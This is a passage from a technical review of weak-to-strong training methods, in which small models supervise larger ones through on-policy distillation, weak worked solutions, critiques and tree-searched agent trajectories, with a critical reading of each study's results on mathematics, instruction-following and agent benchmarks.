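GPT-4 judged the outputs, with another version of GPT-4 as the opponent on Arena-Hard. The team repeated the evaluation with GPT-5 as the judge, and with human raters for about 10% of it. Absolute scores shifted, but the ranking of methods stayed the same. The Qwen student rose from 30.0 to 47.3 with GPT-5, and from 38.3 to 55.2 with the human check. These checks make it fairly unlikely that the improvement is a quirk of GPT-4, but they do not show that people would find the student's replies more accurate. ConG changed most scores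 by less than half a point on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The study did not measure a strong ceiling. The team could have done so by training the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on replies ranked by the same reward model, as it did for the small ones. Without that comparison, readers can't calculate a PGR or tell how much better direct supervision would have been. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) does compare students trained on a weak model's preference labels with students trained on human labels. Its method beat the human labels by about 5% on average.

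### Direct on-policy distillation

Both methods so far train the student on text written by people or other models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the student on text it generates. Distillation means training one model on another's predictions, and it is on-policy when the training text comes from the student.

The small model first goes through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where software checks the final answer. The student then attempts problems of its own. At each position in its attempt, the method takes the 16 tokens that the student considers likeliest and gives each a reward:

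$$r_t(v) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the problem plus everything the student has written so far, $v$ is a candidate token, and the two probabilities come from the small model after and before reinforcement learning. The student receives no other training signal during this stage. The small model doesn't provide solutions or judge the student's answers, and no software checks them.

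For example, a student may be choosing between continuing with "so" and stopping to "check". Reinforcement learning lowered the small model's probability of "so" from 0.5 to 0.4 and raised that of "check" from 0.1 to 0.2. The rewards are the changes in log-probability, −0.22 and +0.69, so training pushes the student towards checking. Ordinary on-policy distillation would instead pull the student towards the small model's final probabilities, in which "so" is still twice as likely as "check". A penalty limits how far the student moves from its own starting point.

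Feng and colleagues tested the students only on AIME 2024 and 2025, which have 30 problems each. Every model attempted each problem 32 times. The table shows the students taught by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This teacher scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 and 24.0% on AIME 2025 before reinforcement learning, and 51.3% and 37.5% after it.

| Student | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
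|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3%, 58.3% | 36.8%, 43.2% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 56.7%, 63.1% | 40.5%, 48.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.5%, 77.6% | 65.6%, 68.8% |

The last two students already outperformed the teacher, so imitating it could easily have made them worse. Ordinary distillation did lower the 7-billion-parameter model's result from 56.7% to about 50%.

These results were scored against a fixed answer key rather than by a judge's preferences, so the claim that students surpassed their teacher is better supported here than for chat. But a gain of 5.1 points on 30 problems is about one and a half problems, and the team compared training settings on the same exams it used to report results, which probably inflated the best scores somewhat.

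The nearest thing to a strong ceiling is the larger model trained with reinforcement learning directly. Feng and colleagues compared this with learning from the small model's shift, at equal numbers of reinforcement learning steps. For the 7-billion-parameter student, learning from the shift generally beat direct training on AIME 2025. The 1,500-step run took about 160 hours on the small model and 320 on the large one, and the transfer added about 4 hours on a quarter as many processors. A separate Qwen3 pair matched direct training at 63.5%, which would be a PGR of 1. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning takes less compute on the small model, but it doesn't show whether the student has reached its full ability, because direct training for a fixed number of steps gives only a lower bound on what the larger model could reach.

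Feng and colleagues justify the signal with the reward formula given earlier, which assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but their reinforcement learning settings use no such penalty. Without it, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the ratio could not be used to compare the rest. Real training stops long before that point, so the ratio shows which way training moved the small model but does not measure the reward exactly. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) builds on the same signal and explicitly does not assume that training reached the optimum.

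The signal is also less reliable in some parts of an attempt than in others. The team found that students with a higher total reward did not always solve more problems. Students trained on the first 6,000 tokens of their attempts moved further in the small model's direction than those trained on the first 2,000, but scored lower (45.6% against 48.8%). This is probably because, late in a long attempt, the student writes text to which both copies of the small model assign low probability. The ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large even when the difference between them is negligible. For example, a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets the same reward, +2.3, as one that rises from 0.05 to 0.5. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) addresses this problem by training only at positions where the two copies' predictions differ substantially, taking into account how much probability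 is involved.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, tested a related method on code as well as mathematics. They add the difference between two small models' predictions to the predictions of a frozen copy of the student, then train the student to match the result. When the two small models were a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter student's score rose from 17.0% to 51.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, above the trained small model's 48.8%. On three code benchmarks, the student's score rose from 57.6% to 60.9%, just below the trained small model's 61.5%.

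In that test, the small model was far better at mathematics than the student, so it was weak only in size. Another test used two untrained models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that were both worse than the student. The difference between them reflects what a model gains from being larger. The student improved from 17.0% to 23.0% on mathematics and by 1.2 points on code. These gains were much smaller than in the earlier test, but they came entirely from weaker models.

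*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) warns that a log-ratio between models of different sizes may be noisy, because it mixes the effect of training with other differences in the models' knowledge. Comparing two copies of one small model avoids this problem, but the student that receives the signal is still a different model. According to *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers have a limited understanding of when such transfer succeeds and between which models. Developers currently have to test each pairing, which is much easier for mathematics, where the answers are known, than for chat.

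## Weak worked solutions and critiques in mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, a small model can also supervise a larger one more directly, by writing out solutions for it to train on. The weak label is then a chain of steps instead of a choice between two answers.

In one experiment, a small model had to find how many roommates John has, given that Bob has 10 and John has five more than twice that number. The model left out the doubling and answered 10 + 5 = 15 instead of 2 × 10 + 5 = 25.

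In mathematical reasoning, unlike on a yes-or-no question, a student that rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and guessing rarely helps when the answer can be any number. There are also many more ways to be wrong, such as missing a condition, adding incorrectly or answering a different question. An early mistake usually makes everything after it wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets five steps in a row right only 59% of the time.

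Naive fine-tuning also copies more than it did before. The student learns to reproduce the weak solution $y$ one token at a time, with the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the solution up to that point. This loss treats the tokens of "10 + 5" exactly like the tokens of a correct step. Unlike a soft label, a written solution carries no mark of the supervisor's doubt, and the 2023 confidence loss does not extend easily to generated text.

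### Selecting solutions, then contrasting them

The roommate problem comes from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024), the first study to apply weak supervision to worked solutions. The study used three small models as supervisors (Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) and Llama 2 70B as the student. It tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each supervisor trained on half of the problems with correct solutions, then wrote solutions to the other half. The student received that second half with the supervisor's solutions, but no correct answers.

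The method has a fine-tuning stage and a preference stage. In the fine-tuning stage, the student first solves the questions itself, with four weak solutions in its prompt as examples that nobody has checked for correctness. The team then keeps only the questions on which the student and the supervisor reached the same final answer.

Agreement between two models is much better evidence when the answer is a number than when it is yes or no. Suppose each model is right 60% of the time and they make independent mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so 69% of the answers they agree on are right. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 numbers, they give the same wrong number only 0.16% of the time, and more than 99% of the shared answers are right. Real models share some mistakes, so the actual figure on GSM8K was 88–92%.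 GPT-4o checked a sample of the kept solutions and found only 73–80% of them free of errors, so some had reached the right number through faulty steps.

The student then trains on the supervisor's solutions to these questions, its own solutions, or both. In the roommate problem, a student that answered 25 would disagree with the supervisor, and the question would be left out of the training data. If the student had also missed the doubling, both flawed solutions could be included.

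The preference stage brings back the discarded questions. The student, now better at the task, solves each question ten times. If at least six attempts end in the same answer, the team treats that answer as correct. Suppose eight of the ten attempts at the roommate problem give 25. The student trains on a pair in which one of those eight solutions is the better response and the supervisor's "10 + 5 = 15" is the worse one. When the supervisor's answer matches the student's most common answer, the supervisor's solution is the better response and a student attempt that reached a different answer is the worse one. The team trained on these pairs with DPO and with a close variant called ORPO.

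The table shows accuracy in percent. The fine-tuning column is for the model that the team trained on both kinds of solution and then took into the preference stage.

| Test and supervisor | Supervisor | Naive fine-tuning | After fine-tuning stage | After preference stage (ORPO) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 63.9 | about 72 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 | about 72 |
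| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.2 | about 72 |
| MATH, Llama 2 7B | 4.4 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 11.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 17.0 | 17.8 |

The ceilings and a few of the lower MATH scores can be calculated from the performance gap recovered (PGR) values that Yang and colleagues published. Naive fine-tuning recovered 8–22% of the gap on GSM8K. On MATH with the Gemma supervisor, the naively fine-tuned student scored below its supervisor. The two stages together did far better, and with Mistral the student matched its GSM8K ceiling.

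The MATH results are weak evidence. Gemma and the student agreed on only 448 of 6,000 questions, too few to train on, so the team added randomly chosen questions on which they disagreed. Only about 30% of the answers in the enlarged set were correct. Training on this set with ORPO raised scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points, while DPO lowered them by 1.4 to 2.6. With 500 test questions and scores near 15%, chance alone shifts a score by about 1.6 points. The team also reports that students beat the ceiling on the hardest MATH problems, which make up 262 of the 500, but this could also be due to chance.

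### How far a prompt gets

Before training, the 70-billion-parameter student solved 18.4% of GSM8K when asked to think step by step without examples. It reached 63.9% under a supervisor that scores 25.2%, so the supervisor seems to have taught it a great deal.

Most of that rise needed no training. With four of Gemma's unchecked solutions in its prompt, the student scored 56.5%, slightly more than after the whole fine-tuning stage (56.0%). A version trained only on its own solutions did better, at 60.1%. With four more carefully chosen examples, the prompt alone reached 64.1%, matching the student's score after both training stages. The student could evidently solve these problems already and mainly needed to see what a solution looks like. Yang and colleagues point out, though, that finding good examples is hard when nobody knows which answers are right.

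The supervisor's solutions were also worse training data than the student's own. With Gemma as supervisor, the student scored 29.0% after training on all the weak solutions and 42.9% after training on those that passed the agreement test. Training on its own unfiltered solutions gave 58.6%, and filtering those by agreement raised the score by only 0.6 points.

The student apparently learned more from contrasting a correct solution with one of the supervisor's mistakes, such as "10 + 5 = 15", than from contrasting two of its own attempts. When the team reran the preference stage with Llama 2 7B as supervisor but built both halves of every pair from the student's own attempts, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Pairs that included a weak solution had raised it by 3.6 points. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the weak model contributed something a prompt could not.

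In preliminary tests with Llama 3 70B, a stronger student, prompting with examples brought out most of the model's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and further training added little or did harm. The team therefore moved to OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems from several subjects, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the supervisor. Prompting did not help there. With four weak solutions as examples, the student scored 8.6%, below the supervisor's 11.8%. Naive fine-tuning gave 12.5%, and the two-stage method gave 15.7%. OlympicArena is a better test of weak supervision than GSM8K, but the test set had 313 questions, so the two-stage method's lead over naive fine-tuning was ten questions.

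### Choosing weak data with a reward model

Keeping only the questions on which the supervisor and student agree discards every question that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tried to recover some of these questions in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*. They trained Qwen1.5 models on eight tasks at once, including GSM8K, using weak models' answers for each task.

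The method starts with naive fine-tuning, after which the student answers the training questions again. It then trains a reward model to score training examples rather than chat replies. The positive examples are answers on which the supervisor and student agree, and the negative examples are the student's answers where they disagree. The reward model then selects the answers it classifies as good from the full weak dataset. A fresh student trains first on the full weak dataset and then on the selected part.

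In the roommate problem, the student would therefore train on "10 + 5 = 15" at least once, in the first round. Whether it trained on the solution again would depend on whether the reward model scored it as more like the answers the two models share or more like the student's own dissenting answers. This test seems risky here, because if the student had correctly answered 25, its solution would be among the negatives, which could teach the reward model to give good reasoning low scores. Zhou and colleagues accept the risk because they want training data that differ from what the student already produces. The selected answers were more accurate than either the supervisor's full set or the student's, and they included a higher proportion of the cases in which only the supervisor was right.

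With a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the method raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 30% to about 50%. Both figures fell as the models grew, and with a 7-billion-parameter student the method and naive fine-tuning performed about equally. In a later test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the method's recovery stayed above 30%. These figures are averages over eight tasks, most of which have short answers such as multiple choice, so they are weaker evidence about worked solutions than the studies of mathematics alone.

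Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the student could keep learning without its supervisor. They had the trained student relabel the data and trained a second copy on those labels, and the copy did worse than the first. Mixing the student's labels with the supervisor's worked better than using the student's alone, but still worse than using the supervisor's alone. They attribute this to overconfidence, since a model that trains on its own answers sees less variety each time. The result agrees with the failure of self-generated pairs in the preference stage on GSM8K. It is harder to reconcile with that study's finding that the student's own solutions made better training text than the weak ones. One difference is that Zhou and colleagues' student had already trained on the weak answers before relabelling, so its labels added less new information.

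### Small teachers that have learned to reason

The weak solutions discussed so far were short. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning on problems with known answers to train models to write long solutions, in which they plan, check and correct their work. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small model trained this way could teach a larger model without that training to write such solutions.

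The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which another group had already trained by reinforcement learning. Each wrote one solution to every problem in the harder part of MATH's training set. The students, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were trained to reproduce these solutions in three versions of the experiment, which used all the solutions, only those with a correct final answer, or only those with a wrong one.

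Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning applied directly to the student as the comparison, in place of the strong ceiling, and otherwise calculated recovery as PGR does. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH test problems.

| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before | All weak solutions | Only correct ones | Direct reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 0.5B teacher | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
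| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 1.5B teacher | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 1.5B teacher | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student recovered 94% of the gap when it trained only on correct solutions. It averaged 50.8% over five tests, slightly above the roughly 49.3% from direct reinforcement learning, and took one twenty-fifth of the training time. The teacher still needed reinforcement learning, but it is less than a quarter of the student's size.

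As on chess in 2023, a student can have a positive recovery score even though training lowered its performance. The student trained on all of the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions recovered 41% of the gap by Yuan and colleagues' formula, but scored eight points lower than it had before this training.

#### Structure against accuracy

To find out what makes a good teacher, Yuan and colleagues then compared the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The larger model was more accurate on AMC, a set of 40 competition problems (42.5% against 27.5%), but it was the worse teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 52.5% on AMC after learning from the smaller model and 40.0%, the same as before training, after learning from the larger one. On MATH, the student scored 71.2% and 67.2% respectively. Among teachers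 without reinforcement learning, increasing their size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their students' scores.

Even when trained only on solutions with the wrong final answer, the same student rose from 30.7% to 43.8% on the average of the five tests, compared with 45.6% for all solutions and 50.8% for correct ones. One published example suggests why. In a problem about counting sequences of sets, the teacher found the right formula, a sum of ten powers, but gave the last digit of $5^{10}$ as 0 instead of 5. Nearly everything before its wrong final answer was worth copying, and the student that learned from this teacher solved the problem correctly. By contrast, the mistake in the roommate solution is in its plan, "10 + 5", so a student learns nothing useful from it.

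Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to reason explicitly matters more than its size or accuracy. The evidence supports this with two caveats. The small teacher had trained on MATH by reinforcement learning, which gave it an advantage on this kind of problem in addition to its better format. Accuracy also still mattered, since removing the wrong solutions helped with both small teachers in the table.

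#### What the student brought

If the student mostly learns structure, the supervisor may help little more than a good prompt would. Yuan and colleagues' only prompting baseline is the student's own score with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step. They did not give the student a long example solution, as Yang and colleagues did with short ones, or ask it for longer answers. The 7-billion-parameter student wrote 883 tokens per answer before training and 1,546 after it, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning on each problem.

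They also trained a student on LIMO, a curated set of high-quality long solutions. It scored 70.4% on MATH, about the same as the student trained on all of the small teacher's solutions (71.2%). LIMO contains different problems, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but its better solutions did not lead to a higher score here.

The choice of student also matters. All of Yuan and colleagues' students were Qwen2.5 models, which can improve with very little supervision. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several models on eight mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 32 points on MATH, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model gained 11. When they replaced half or more of the answers with wrong ones, the Llama model generalized worse, while Qwen models with strong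 mathematical pretraining tolerated noisy answers. They also cite earlier experiments in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones.

They traced the difference to pretraining and could change it. Llama models learned under weak supervision after fine-tuning on solutions that spelled out the reasoning, and did even better when they first received extra mathematical pretraining. Fine-tuning on the same questions with only the final solutions did not work. This supports Yuan and colleagues' claim about structure. It also means that a Qwen student's gain may come more from its pretraining than from the supervisor, so the experiment would be more convincing with Llama students.

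### Critiques of the student's own answer

A weak model that cannot solve a problem may still notice something wrong with a solution. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a useful critique is easier for a weak model to give than a correct label, because it can point the student in a useful direction without containing the right answer or finding every error. Earlier work had tried similar ideas. For example, critic training was one of the baselines that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand before their agents started.

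In the roommate problem, the student would now write the first solution. Suppose it misses the doubling. The weak model might reply that the solution has not used every condition in the question, without working out the answer itself. The student then reads the question, its solution and the critique, and writes a new solution, which has a good chance of reaching 25. But if the student had first written 25 and the weak model wrongly objected that John has only five more roommates than Bob, the student might change its answer to 15.

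#### At inference time

Jin and colleagues first tried this without any training. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) critiqued Phi-4 (14 billion), and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model critiqued an 8-billion-parameter one. The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), IFEval (which checks whether a model follows precise instructions) and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns count a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right.

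| Test | Student alone, one attempt | With critique, one attempt | Student alone, 16 attempts | With critique, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems itself, so it did not need to be able to do the student's work to help. But the gains on reasoning are small. On AIME, critiques led to two more correct answers out of 60, both with one attempt and with 16. On GPQA, they raised the one-attempt score by 1.5 points, or about three questions.

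The larger GPQA gain at 16 attempts is hard to interpret because each question has four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, so anything that makes the student vary its answers more will raise this score, whether or not it reasons better. The IFEval result is much more reliable, but following instructions is a different skill from solving problems.

Jin and colleagues also tested how much critique quality matters by attaching one critique per GPQA question to several of the student's answers. With four attempts, the student alone scored 74.8%. The score rose to 80.3% with critiques chosen, using the answer key, because they had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one. It fell to 68.2% with critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and to 72.2% with random critiques, so an unselected critique could be worse than none.

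A student that revises its answer after reading a comment also gets more computation than one that answers once. The experiment lacks a control in which the student critiques itself or is simply told to check its work. Without that control, we can't separate what the weak model noticed from what the student would have noticed on a second look. In the roommate problem, "check that you have used every condition" would suit almost any wrong answer, so a standard instruction could give the same advice without a critic.

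#### At training time

The training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), aims to make the student behave as if it had read the critique without seeing it. The student writes eight answers to each question, the weak model critiques each one, and the student then revises each answer. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

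For the critiques that survive, the student's teacher is a frozen copy of itself with the critique in its prompt:

$$L = \sum_{t} \text{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the student's original answer, $f$ is the critique, and KL measures how far the student's predictions for the next token are from the frozen copy's. Suppose the student began its roommate solution with "10 + 5". If the critique in its prompt points out a missing condition, the frozen copy should give "2 × 10" a higher probability at that point, and training moves the student's predictions towards the copy's. OPCD uses the weak model only to write text for the prompt and takes every probability from the strong model, unlike the on-policy methods in the previous section, which took this signal from a small model's own predictions.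 The student writes new answers after each round of training, so the critiques address its current mistakes.

Jin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model critique a 4-billion-parameter one on 129 GPQA questions, then tested the larger model on another 121. Its average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The share of questions it solved at least once in eight attempts reached 76.9%, up from 70.3%, only in the tenth round. Jin and colleagues report the best round for each measure, so the two reported gains come from different rounds. With only 121 test questions, the final gain of about one point in average accuracy is too small to distinguish from no gain.

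Training was steadier on instruction following than on scientific reasoning. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the training loss fell smoothly. Jin and colleagues suggest that scientific reasoning needs every step to be right, so vague critiques help less reliably there.

The paper presents critiques as an alternative to direct distillation, in which the student learns from the weak model's answers or probabilities. It gives reasons to prefer critiques but reports no score for a student trained by direct distillation, so it does not show which works better. The closest available evidence comes from the other studies in this section, where naive fine-tuning on weak solutions can make a student perform worse than it did before training, as happened with the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. With critiques, the student at least writes its own solution.

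Two papers from August 2026 move further from using weak models to supply labels, though the strong model still solves the problems in both. *CritICL* (2026) turns weaker models' mistakes into critiques and retrieves relevant ones for a stronger model's prompt, with no fine-tuning. *Woodpecker Distillation* (2026) uses a weak model to alter individual steps in a strong model's reasoning and looks for changes that lead the strong model to the right answer.

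### Where the correct answers came in

All of these experiments used problems with checkable answers. Software compared the student's final answer with a key or, for IFEval, checked whether the response followed the instructions. The 313 OlympicArena test questions had known final answers, although Yang and colleagues describe OlympicArena as having no definitive answers. They left out the problems that needed test cases or an expert to judge. Several studies also used correct answers before or during the student's training.

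| Study | Correct answers used to train the weak model | Correct answers used to choose the student's training data |
|---|---|---|
| *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* | Yes, except on OlympicArena | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes, through reinforcement learning | Only in the correct-only version |
| Jin and colleagues, reasoning | No | Yes |

Training the weak model on correct answers fits the analogy with human overseers, who have some expertise, but filtering the student's data with an answer key does not, because an overseer with the key could train the student on it directly. Jin and colleagues do not report the natural comparison for OPCD, which is reinforcement learning on the same 129 questions.

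In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, using an answer key to filter out wrong solutions improved the student's results on MATH. With the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student gained 18.8 points with the filter and 11.0 without it. With the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student gained 9.0 points with the filter and lost 8.2 without it.

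## Weak supervision of agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that acts in software or a simulated world, and it gets a response after every action. An agent task starts with an instruction $u$. The agent takes an action $a_1$, receives an observation $o_1$, chooses its next action, and continues until it finishes or runs out of steps. The full sequence is its trajectory:

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_n, o_n)$$

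In the studies below, the environment (the software or simulated world) gives each finished trajectory a score $G(e)$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a shopper asks for blue running shoes in size 9 for under 60 dollars. The agent searches, opens a listing at 55 dollars, picks the size and buys. But size 9 costs 72 dollars, so the agent has gone over budget. A weak supervisor that judged only the second action, opening the 55-dollar listing, would see nothing wrong. Suppose a stronger agent instead leaves the first listing, searches again with the size in the query and reads two descriptions before choosing. A supervisor that has always bought from the first page of results might mistake the extra steps for aimless browsing and score them lower.

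A single label for a whole trajectory also does not identify which action was responsible for it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as trajectories get longer.

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), a paper on training agents to use large sets of software tools, describes the same difficulties. Early errors can spoil later steps even when the final answer looks plausible, and several trajectories may satisfy the user. Having a language model give each whole trajectory a single score doesn't solve this, because the model's strictness varies and the resulting rankings are noisy.

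### Arranging a weak agent's attempts in a tree

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, trained a strong agent on a weak agent's trajectories, including the failed ones, in three text-based environments. In the main experiment, the weak agent was Llama 2 7B and the strong agent was Llama 2 13B, so the gap in size was small.

| Environment | Task | Average turns in an expert demonstration | Score |
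|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a request | 4.9 | 0 to 1, by how well the product matches |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out elementary science experiments | 14.4 | 0 to 1, by subgoals reached |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores | 10.1 | 1 if completed, otherwise 0 |

The weak agent first learned to imitate expert demonstrations. It then attempted each training task several times, with different sampling settings to make the attempts vary, and the environment scored every attempt.

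The team merged the attempts at each task into a tree. Each node is one step, made up of an observation, the agent's written thought and its action. Two attempts share nodes until their actions differ at all or their observations differ too much, and then they split into separate branches.

For example, the weak agent might try to buy the shoes three times, starting with the same search each time:

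- It opens shoe A and buys it without choosing a size (score 0.5).
- It opens shoe A, chooses size 9 and buys it (score 1.0).
- It opens shoe B and buys it without choosing a size (score 0.2).

Opening shoe A has an average score of 0.75, and opening shoe B has 0.2. The tree therefore scores individual steps, although the environment scores only the finished purchase.

That credit depends on what the weak agent did next. Shoe B may have been the better product, and the third attempt may have failed only because the agent forgot the size, but opening shoe B would still look like a mistake. An action that leads to success only when a more capable agent takes the next steps will get a low average, so the tree does not solve the problem of unfamiliar good actions.

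### Two ways to train the student

The first method turns each fork in the tree into a preference pair. After the agent opens shoe A, choosing a size and then buying is the better continuation, and buying immediately is the worse one. The two trajectories are identical up to that point, so the pair isolates the decision that made one better. The student learns from these pairs by preference optimization, much as students did with contrasting solutions in the mathematics experiments.

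A penalty keeps the student close to the weak agent during this training. On ScienceWorld, the student scored about 55 when the penalty's weight was 0.1. At a weight of 0.5 it scored 49.2, below the 53.6 of a strong agent trained on expert demonstrations. The lower score is unsurprising, because the weak agent that the penalty pulls the student towards scored only 41.2.

The second method selects one path per task and has the student imitate it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs, which repeatedly walks down the tree and at each fork picks the step $v$ with the highest value of

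$$\frac{r(v)}{c(v)} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{c(v)}}$$

Here $r(v)$ is the total score collected through step $v$, $c(v)$ is the number of visits to it, $C$ is the number of visits to the step before it, and $\gamma$ sets how much to favour steps that the search has rarely tried. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and one visit per attempt, opening shoe A gets $0.75 + 0.37 = 1.12$ and opening shoe B gets $0.2 + 0.52 = 0.72$. Once the search ends, the method takes the step with the highest average score at each fork. In this example, those steps lead to the successful purchase of shoe A, and the student learns to reproduce them by ordinary fine-tuning.

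Attempts share a node only if they took the same actions up to that point, so every complete path in the tree is a sequence of actions that the weak agent took. The search therefore can't join the start of one attempt to the end of another, although Ye and colleagues describe it as combining the best nodes into a new trajectory. The student imitates an attempt that the environment scored highly. Failed attempts help to select it, but the student doesn't train on them. This is close to what Yuan and colleagues did in mathematics when they kept only the solutions with correct answers.

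### Results

The table shows average scores out of 100, with success rates in brackets where Ye and colleagues reported them separately. The two are the same for ALFWorld. On WebShop, buying a product that only partly fits the request seems to count as a success, which would explain why the success rates are much higher than the scores.

| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
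| Weak agent, trained on expert demonstrations | 47.1 (87.0) | 41.2 (55.5) | 44.8 |
| Student, preference pairs from forks | 53.2 (97.0) | 55.4 (61.1) | 56.0 |
| Student, paths chosen by tree search | 56.9 (99.0) | 58.2 (66.8) | 57.5 |
| Strong agent, trained on expert demonstrations | 51.0 (94.0) | 53.6 (59.2) | 51.5 |
| The same strong agent, best of eight attempts | 52.3 (96.0) | 55.3 (60.7) | 55.2 |
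| The same strong agent, then preference pairs from its own attempts | 52.0 (97.5) | 54.9 (61.1) | 53.7 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 (96.5) | 56.9 (63.5) | 59.0 |

The ceiling is the expert-trained strong agent after further training to prefer expert demonstrations over its own attempts. Against this ceiling, the tree-search student has a PGR of 88% on WebShop, 108% on ScienceWorld and 89% on ALFWorld. The paper's text reports that weak supervision recovered "up to 39.4%" of the ceiling's performance, which does not match the paper's table.

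The student trained on preference pairs, which learns directly from the failures, did worse than the tree-search student in all three environments. The evidence that failures are useful training material is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The table doesn't include a naive student trained on all of the weak agent's trajectories regardless of their scores, so we can't tell how much either method adds to simple imitation.

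Some of the leads are also small. Of the 134 ALFWorld test tasks, the tree-search student completed 77 and the expert-trained strong agent completed 69. Chance alone shifts a score like this by about six tasks. On ScienceWorld, the student beat the ceiling when each tree had six attempts, but with seven attempts it scored 54.9, two points below the ceiling.

A bigger concern is that the expert-trained agents may have been undertrained. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024), whose setup Ye and colleagues followed, reports much higher WebShop scores for the same two models trained on expert demonstrations. Its 13-billion-parameter agent scored 66.3, compared with 51.0 here, and even its 7-billion-parameter agent scored 63.1, which is higher than every score in the WebShop column. Ye and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain some of the difference.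 If their strong agents were well below their potential, a student could catch up with them more easily. The gains persisted with a stronger baseline, though. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 agent scored 65.1 on WebShop after training on expert demonstrations and 70.4 with the tree-search method.

### What the environment supplied

The method of Ye and colleagues depends on scores from the environment, although they say it relies entirely on weak models. The weak agent produced every trajectory, but the environment's scores determined both the preference pairs and the path that the search selected. On a task without such scores, a human overseer would have to judge which trajectories were good.

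It is also unclear whether the student started from the pretrained model or from the version already trained on expert demonstrations. In the second case, the student would have learned from the experts as well as from the weak agent.

The paper's theoretical guarantee depends on the environment too. Leaving out a term that cancels, it says that the student's expected score is at least

$$R(\pi^*) - C\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{weak}}) + \log(N/\delta)}{N}}$$

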